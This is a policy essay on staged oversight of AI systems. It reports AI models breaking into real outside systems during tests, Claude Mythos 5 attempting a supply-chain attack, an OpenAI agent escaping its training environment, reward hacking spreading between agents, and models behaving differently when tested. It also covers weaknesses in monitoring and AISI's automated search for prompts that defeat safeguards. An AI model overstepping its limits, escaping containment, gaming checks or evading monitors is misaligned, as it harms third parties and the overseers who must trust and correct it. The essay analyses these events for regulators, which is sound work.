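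AISI spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

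| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs in which it broke in | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | | $429 | $168 |

The success rate went from zero to 100% between one model and the next. A regulator watching only that rate would have had no warning. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

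The conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A company with an alert security team might have stopped them. But an attacker who fails can try again for another $168, and attackers also look for ways around safeguards. AISI reported in February that it had automated the search for prompts that defeat even the best-defended systems.

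AISI also estimates the longest cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that pace too. If the length doubled every 4.7 months, a model could handle tasks about six times as long by the end of a one-year trial, and about 200 times as long by the end of three years, the longest Utah allows for one of its AI pilots. The 200-fold figure is not a forecast, but an observation period measured in years is too long for cyber capability.

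Tests did better than deployment here, because AISI learned how dangerous the models could be without anyone being attacked. The tests were still late for GPT-6 Astra, which was released to selected organisations on 3 September, with all paying ChatGPT users to follow within days (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). AISI published its result on 1 December. It was quicker with GPT-6.2 Astra, testing a version between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI itself rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability at launch. AISI had no legal power to hold back either model.

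Downloadable models also limit how much time governments have to act. AISI found in 2026 that the best of them matched the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, a shorter lag than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. If that lag held for GPT-6 Astra, a model with equivalent cyber skills and no enforceable safeguards would become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. AISI warns that the pattern may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability, which could give governments more time.

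A regulator could schedule observation by model version instead of by date. The tests would then have to be ready before each version, which seems hard to do reliably when a single range takes five months to build.

### Misalignment that nobody notices

A misaligned model may do harm that looks like ordinary work, so nobody complains. The main public evidence on this kind of failure is what developers publish about themselves. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In August 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models.

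Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons for rating the risk "low". The models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, so they probably could not do much harm unnoticed. The misalignment Anthropic knows about should cause little harm, and undetected severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If something did go wrong, monitoring and other controls would probably contain it.

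In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, using Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

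These two judgements are compatible, because a model with limited capabilities is not very dangerous even if its intentions are bad, and we can know that without knowing its intentions. But this holds only while models remain limited, and Anthropic had already built a more capable one.

The doubt about Anthropic's methods matters because a clean result means little if a dangerous model would also have produced one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that the checks clear a safe model 95% of the time. If they miss one dangerous model in ten, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 1%. If they miss six in ten, a pass lowers it only to about 7%. (The figures are invented, since nobody knows the real miss rate.)

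The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator or journalist with only the public version would therefore have overrated Anthropic's chances of noticing misbehaviour. The weaker monitoring also casts doubt on the last step of Anthropic's argument, that controls would contain whatever went wrong. Much of the monitoring the report describes reviews a model's activity afterwards, which may be soon enough to undo a bad code change but not to recover stolen files.

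METR's review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

Models may also act differently when they are being tested, which Anthropic's report lists among its limitations.

Anthropic's own failures show that a problem can stay hidden for months. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January 2026, that the search had missed. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

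Staff found the missing transcripts in August because they were gathering material to share with METR, an outside examiner. The record of the break-in had existed for seven months by then. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found no other cases as serious. The search was thorough, but it relied on one of Anthropic's models to judge the behaviour of others.

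The other failure involved Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. When a filter is off, people get their answers, so users had no reason to report anything.

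More months of use would not have exposed either failure, because nobody was reading the transcripts. Staged oversight can catch hidden misalignment only if each stage includes a search by people who have access to the logs and a reason to examine them closely.

### Cheating that could spread between agents

Developers test most models one at a time, but companies increasingly run many AI agents together. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its work may depend on what other agents have done.

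Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by exploiting how someone checks it, for example by making software pass its tests without fixing the fault. In a group, an agent that reads a teammate's work might copy such a trick or unknowingly build on a false result. Tests of single agents cannot measure how often either happens.

This matters even if agents rarely cheat unprompted. If each agent had a 1% chance of doing so, a group of 250 would have a 92% chance of containing at least one that cheats. At 0.1%, the chance would still be 22%. If the other agents then copied it, cheating could become normal in the released system even though the developer had tested single agents thousands of times and found a low rate.

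Deployment has an advantage over the usual tests here because companies already run large groups of agents on real work. But users see only the finished product, and successful reward hacking looks like good work. A regulator would need to know how many agents worked together and which ones saw each other's output, and no incident report now requires that information. Outside investigators can also study groups. After agents hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, METR investigated how they had collaborated, behaved and reasoned. Developers can test groups before release, and would probably find this failure sooner that way. Harder cases may involve agents from different companies, which no single developer can test together.

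### Harm before release

A staged release starts when a product first reaches the public, but the risk can begin earlier. Anthropic's August report disclosed Model 2, an unreleased system more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which the company had no plans to sell. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate engineering, but no public trial would have included it.

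The worry about such use is that it speeds up AI development. Developers would then have less time to find the flaws in one model before building the next, and a misaligned model could influence its successor. Anthropic had set a warning threshold at twice the pace of progress from before AI began to help. In August it judged that it had not crossed this threshold, but with less confidence than before.

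METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the warning threshold by then.

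Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected and not on what it had observed from current models. By then, nearly four months had passed since the date METR examined. In May, METR had also found that the previous report, the February edition, did not support its conclusion on automated research.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is sensible, because publishing methods for faster research could spread the problem METR was investigating. METR could state its main conclusions, and it published a table describing what it could and could not discuss.

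Readers still have to take a good deal on trust. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to put it together, so another expert might have read it differently. A government could solve part of this problem by reading the evidence in confidence. Under SB 53, California already receives confidential summaries of developers' assessments of internal use, but the developers write them, and METR's two reviews suggest that such a summary could be too favourable without being dishonest.

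Outside access has improved. Akinai (2026) reports in a Japanese news outlet that on 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All of this access depends on the companies' continued consent.

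Tests can also do harm before release. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an internal test, OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI made this serious response within weeks, without an order from a regulator.

AISI also had an incident while comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It had deliberately left the internet connection on, as it usually did then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. These actions included an attempted supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install.

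AISI published its report on the incident on 4 August and has since changed how it secures its tests. By 28 September it also had a new evaluation that simulates the chance to carry out a supply-chain attack, so a model can misbehave without affecting anyone. In that evaluation GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for 25 days by then, made unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI had published both an account of a real failure and a safe test for the same behaviour within eight weeks, which is about as fast as this kind of learning has happened.

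## Would staged oversight entrench risky AI systems?

Finding a fault early helps only if somebody can still restrict the system. Staged oversight could make that harder, because each stage adds users, and a regulator who has approved three expansions has a reason to defend them. For AI, the seriousness of this problem depends on how people access the system. A company can quickly change the model behind its chatbot, but nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

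### Withdrawing a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can replace it for everyone at once. In 2025, OpenAI took about four days to undo an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Governments can also act quickly. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI cut off its Italian users within about a day.

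Some Italians kept using ChatGPT despite the order, which came when the service was only four months old. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools for getting around internet blocks. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. OpenAI restored the service after four weeks, once it had added an age check and clearer privacy information.

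People can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which was probably several hundred thousand people. The retirement took six months even though OpenAI wanted it and had a newer model to offer.

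A model is harder to withdraw from organisations that have built it into their work. In February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them but gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the order in March. Nobody had found a dangerous fault in the models, so the episode is a poor guide to what the government would do in an emergency. Still, the government thought its military needed six months to stop using the models, even though it was eager to drop the supplier.

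Many more people and businesses rely on AI now than in 2023. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. According to Census Bureau surveys, a quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Most users want a working assistant and would accept a different model. A regulator could therefore probably remove one faulty model if a good substitute existed, but would struggle if every leading model had the same fault.

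### Committed money

In October 2026, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including data centres, energy and leases of up to 30 years, though some items in the total are unrelated. The tobacco company Altria gained a reason to fight for e-cigarettes when it bought a stake in Juul for about 0.4% of that amount.

This money ties the companies to AI as a whole more than to any one model, because a data centre that served a withdrawn model can serve its replacement. The companies would lose much more from a general slowdown than from losing one model. Even spread equally over 30 years, $3 trillion is about $100 billion a year, and they owe most of it even if a regulator blocks all new releases.

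Developers have nevertheless stopped work for safety reasons. In September an AI agent escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was training it, and the company suspended training and tests of its strongest models. OpenAI said it lost ground to competitors as a result (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

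Both pauses were voluntary and apparently short, and no customer lost a product, so they are weak evidence that a company would accept a long pause ordered by a regulator. They do suggest that companies would resist a pause least before a release, when nobody yet relies on the model.

### Models that nobody can recall

In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator had the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek removed from the country's app stores for about ten weeks. People who already had the app kept it. The regulator could do even less about the model itself, because the company had published its weights and anyone could run a copy.

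American companies have since built Chinese models of this kind into their products. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compared these models with Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress provided $1.9 billion to replace it from 2020 and had to add about $3 billion in December 2024. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that the two committees' chairmen, both Republicans, warn that removing entrenched Chinese models would likewise take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

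The companies' own estimates are shorter. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It told the committees it would need about six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, and less time for most of the others, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Software is easier to replace than equipment on thousands of towers, so the comparison with Huawei probably exaggerates the work any one company would face.

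The comparison is better at the level of the whole economy, because the government does not know who uses the models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so spending figures are a poor measure of use. If Alibaba found a dangerous fault in Qwen, it could not correct Airbnb's copies. The American government could order Airbnb to correct them, but it would have to find all the other users before it could order them to do the same, and people who wanted the model for crime would ignore the order.

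A regulator therefore has its best chance to control a downloadable model before the developer publishes it. After that, staged oversight can limit which banks or hospitals use the model but not how many people have it.

### Rules can become entrenched too

Acting early has its own risk, since a bad rule can outlast the reasons for it, as Nigeria's ban on phone companies did. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) challenges the widespread view that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. Regulators are also not very good at predicting what companies will do. *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026), by Steven Wegener of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, cites a review of 13 environmental rules which found that firms did not comply in the way the agency expected in nearly 70% of cases.

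AI already has an example in the computing thresholds that some laws use to identify the most capable models. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, took 90 to 99% of the computing power used in training when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They also train models on text written by other models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that several countries were building their laws on the assumption that improvement comes mainly from pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods.

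Yet the early AI rules have been easy to change. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used a computing threshold, and President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. The European Commission can revise the AI Act's threshold without a new law, and legislators postponed the Act's high-risk rules before those rules took effect. So far, the political risk to early AI rules has been repeal or delay more than permanence. That could change once companies have paid to comply and want their rivals held to the same rules.

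Rules may also favour large firms. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, notes that regulation can create barriers to entry for startups. Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. A $1 million audit would take 10% of a company's yearly revenue if it earns $10 million, but 0.01% if it earns $10 billion. California reduced this effect by applying most of SB 53's duties only to large developers, which means it watches small ones less closely.

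An essay in Lawfare proposes that legislators write temporary laws, and suggests that doing nothing may be best. An expiry date on a rule protects companies from a regulator's mistake, because the rule lapses if nobody defends it, while an expiry date on permission to operate protects the public from a company's mistake. A government could use both, but it has to decide which mistake would be harder to undo. An expiring rule seems reasonable for a hosted chatbot that writes advertising copy. For an AI system that could help someone attack a power grid, the company should have to justify continuing.

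### Four designs for keeping the power to act

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks AI could transform society should want governments to make radical efforts to keep their options open. Researchers, companies and industry leaders have proposed several ways to do this.

In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, the law professors Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener recommend that regulators of new technologies plan periodic reviews and update the rules as evidence arrives. If a technology could have extreme effects, regulators should first specify them and then work through scenarios, since an ordinary review would have no data on a disaster that had not happened. Rowell and Wiener also expect companies and users to evade rules or turn against them, so they want regulators to plan for coping with harm as well as preventing it.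 For downloadable AI, this could mean repairing critical software before models with dangerous hacking skills become public.

Wegener proposes an evidence-first procedure in which an agency sorts its assumptions into what it can estimate now, what it can learn only by observing, and what is a value judgement that no data will settle. The agency would stop refining its forecasts once further work added little. It would then publish a plan for measuring the unknowns, a table of its value judgements, and dates for reviewing the rule. This would have helped the FAA, which listed readiness indicators without saying how many flights would be enough. But Wegener's reviews are not binding, so an agency could hold one, find a serious problem and leave the rule unchanged.

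Under an if-then commitment, a company agrees to add safeguards if its model shows a specified capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example of a capability that should trigger this obligation, which is helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Testers could measure this by asking novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing their success rates. Such a test can give a warning before anyone is hurt, but the company still decides how large an increase in success requires safeguards.

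**Limits that rise with safeguards.** In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that all leading laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the agreement.

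| Design | Who decides | What prompts a decision | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive regulation | Regulator | A scheduled review | The current rule continues |
| Evidence-first procedure | Regulator | A scheduled review that binds nobody | The current rule continues |
| If-then commitments | Developer | A test result | The developer can carry on |
| OpenAI leaders' proposal | Not specified | Reaching a capability limit | Developers should stop, but nobody can make them |

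Only the OpenAI proposal assumes that development stops unless someone shows it is safe to continue. Its shared limit would also restrain the strongest companies first, unlike the fixed cost of an audit. Both features make the proposal attractive for preventing entrenchment, but it depends on a good measure of capability.

### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI suggests perplexity, which Pachocki (2026) had proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common measure for safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability p, its loss on that piece is −ln p. Researchers average the loss over a large sample, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

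Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It says nothing about reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, gives some of his figures:

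| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan adds that a company can shift its loss figure by changing how it trains or scores the model. He also says a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each laboratory measures loss with its own code, so he thinks outsiders can compare only the trends.

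Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the perplexity figures but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though they were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

Another estimate suggests that a limit on perplexity would still slow progress. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall (range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. A regulator would gain time but could not rely on the limit to cap what AI can do.

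Kaplan prefers to track several measures together: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to turn into a limit, because laboratories would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict. Pachocki's proposal also allows for measurements besides loss, so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange might suggest.

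### An illustration: an AI agent service

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that reads a small business's email, books travel and pays invoices. The scheme below is an illustration and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

In the first stage, the company may serve 1,000 businesses, each of which may give the agent ten tasks a day and let it spend at most $500 a day. After 90 days the agent will have done up to 900,000 tasks. If the checks would catch every seriously harmful task and have found none, the rule of three puts the rate of harm at no more than about 1 in 300,000. If they catch only one harmful task in ten, the limit is about 1 in 30,000. The next stage would allow 50,000 businesses and 500,000 tasks a day, so at that higher limit there could be up to about 17 harmful tasks a day even after a clean first stage.

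The spending limit matters because the agents share a model and could all fail at once. Even then, they could spend no more than $500,000 a day in the first stage and $25 million a day in the next. The regulator could require the company to hold that much in cash or insurance.

The company would send its records to an auditor. These would include the number of tasks and how many agents worked together, and they would come from software that the agents cannot edit. To avoid a conflict of interest, the regulator would choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on all such companies. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) cites the credit rating agencies as a warning, since they gave top grades to many shaky mortgage securities while the banks selling those securities paid the fees.

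Each week the auditor would read 1,000 tasks chosen at random. A fault that affects one task in 1,000 has about a 63% chance of appearing in a week's sample and a 98% chance within four weeks. Random sampling would miss much rarer faults, so the auditor would also get banks' records of disputed payments, which the company does not control.

The permission would name these triggers:

| Trigger | Required response |
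|---|---|
| Six unauthorised payments within four weeks | No new customers until the auditor has explained the cause |
| An agent evades a restriction or hides what it did, even if nobody is harmed | Return to the previous model within 24 hours |
| The company replaces the model | The new model serves only 100 businesses for the first four weeks |
| A week's records are missing | No new customers until they arrive |

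The threshold of six is a compromise between flagging an acceptable service and missing a worse one. If the regulator tolerates one unauthorised payment in 100,000 tasks, it should expect about three such payments over four weeks of full use in the first stage. A service with that rate would reach six by chance about 7% of the time, and one with four times that rate would reach it about 97% of the time. The threshold would have to rise with the number of tasks.

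The permission would end after 12 months unless the regulator renewed it in writing. If the company had supplied complete records on time, it could keep its existing customers for three more months while the regulator decided, so that a slow agency would not close a safe service. Customers would also need an easy way to take back their records and pay invoices themselves, because a regulator will hesitate to close a service if closing it would leave thousands of suppliers unpaid.

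### What the scheme would miss

The cap applies to each service separately, but many services may use the same model. If 200 companies each ran a pilot with 1,000 businesses on one model, 200,000 businesses would depend on it, and a single fault could affect them all. The regulator would need a second cap on the total number of businesses using each model across all services.

The scheme also starts too late to cover what developers do with a model in their own laboratories. Some campaigners want three to nine months of public use before a developer may use a model for internal research. Lorica doubts that this would help, because ordinary customers do not give a model access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes figures more relevant to this risk, including how much of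 the research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. Outsiders would need access to check such figures, and METR has shown how much a company may still keep from the public.

Businesses that the cap turns away could download a free model and run an agent on their own computers, with no spending limit or auditor. Many probably would if the official service were slow or expensive. A strict scheme could then protect its own customers while pushing the most careless users toward unmonitored agents.

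An agent might behave well because it can tell that someone is checking. Records outside its control would help auditors check actions such as payments, but an auditor may not notice that the agent wrote a sensible-looking email to mislead someone. A year of records from 1,000 businesses also wouldn't show what happens when most companies use agents and the agents mainly deal with each other.

Finally, the cap limits the number of customers but not how much each comes to rely on the service. A business may let its bookkeeper go after six months, and returning its records would not replace the bookkeeper. The regulator could ask about this at each renewal and leave the cap unchanged if too many customers had no other way to pay their bills. If it waited until 50,000 businesses were in that position, refusing to renew would hurt them badly, even if the agent had proved unsafe.
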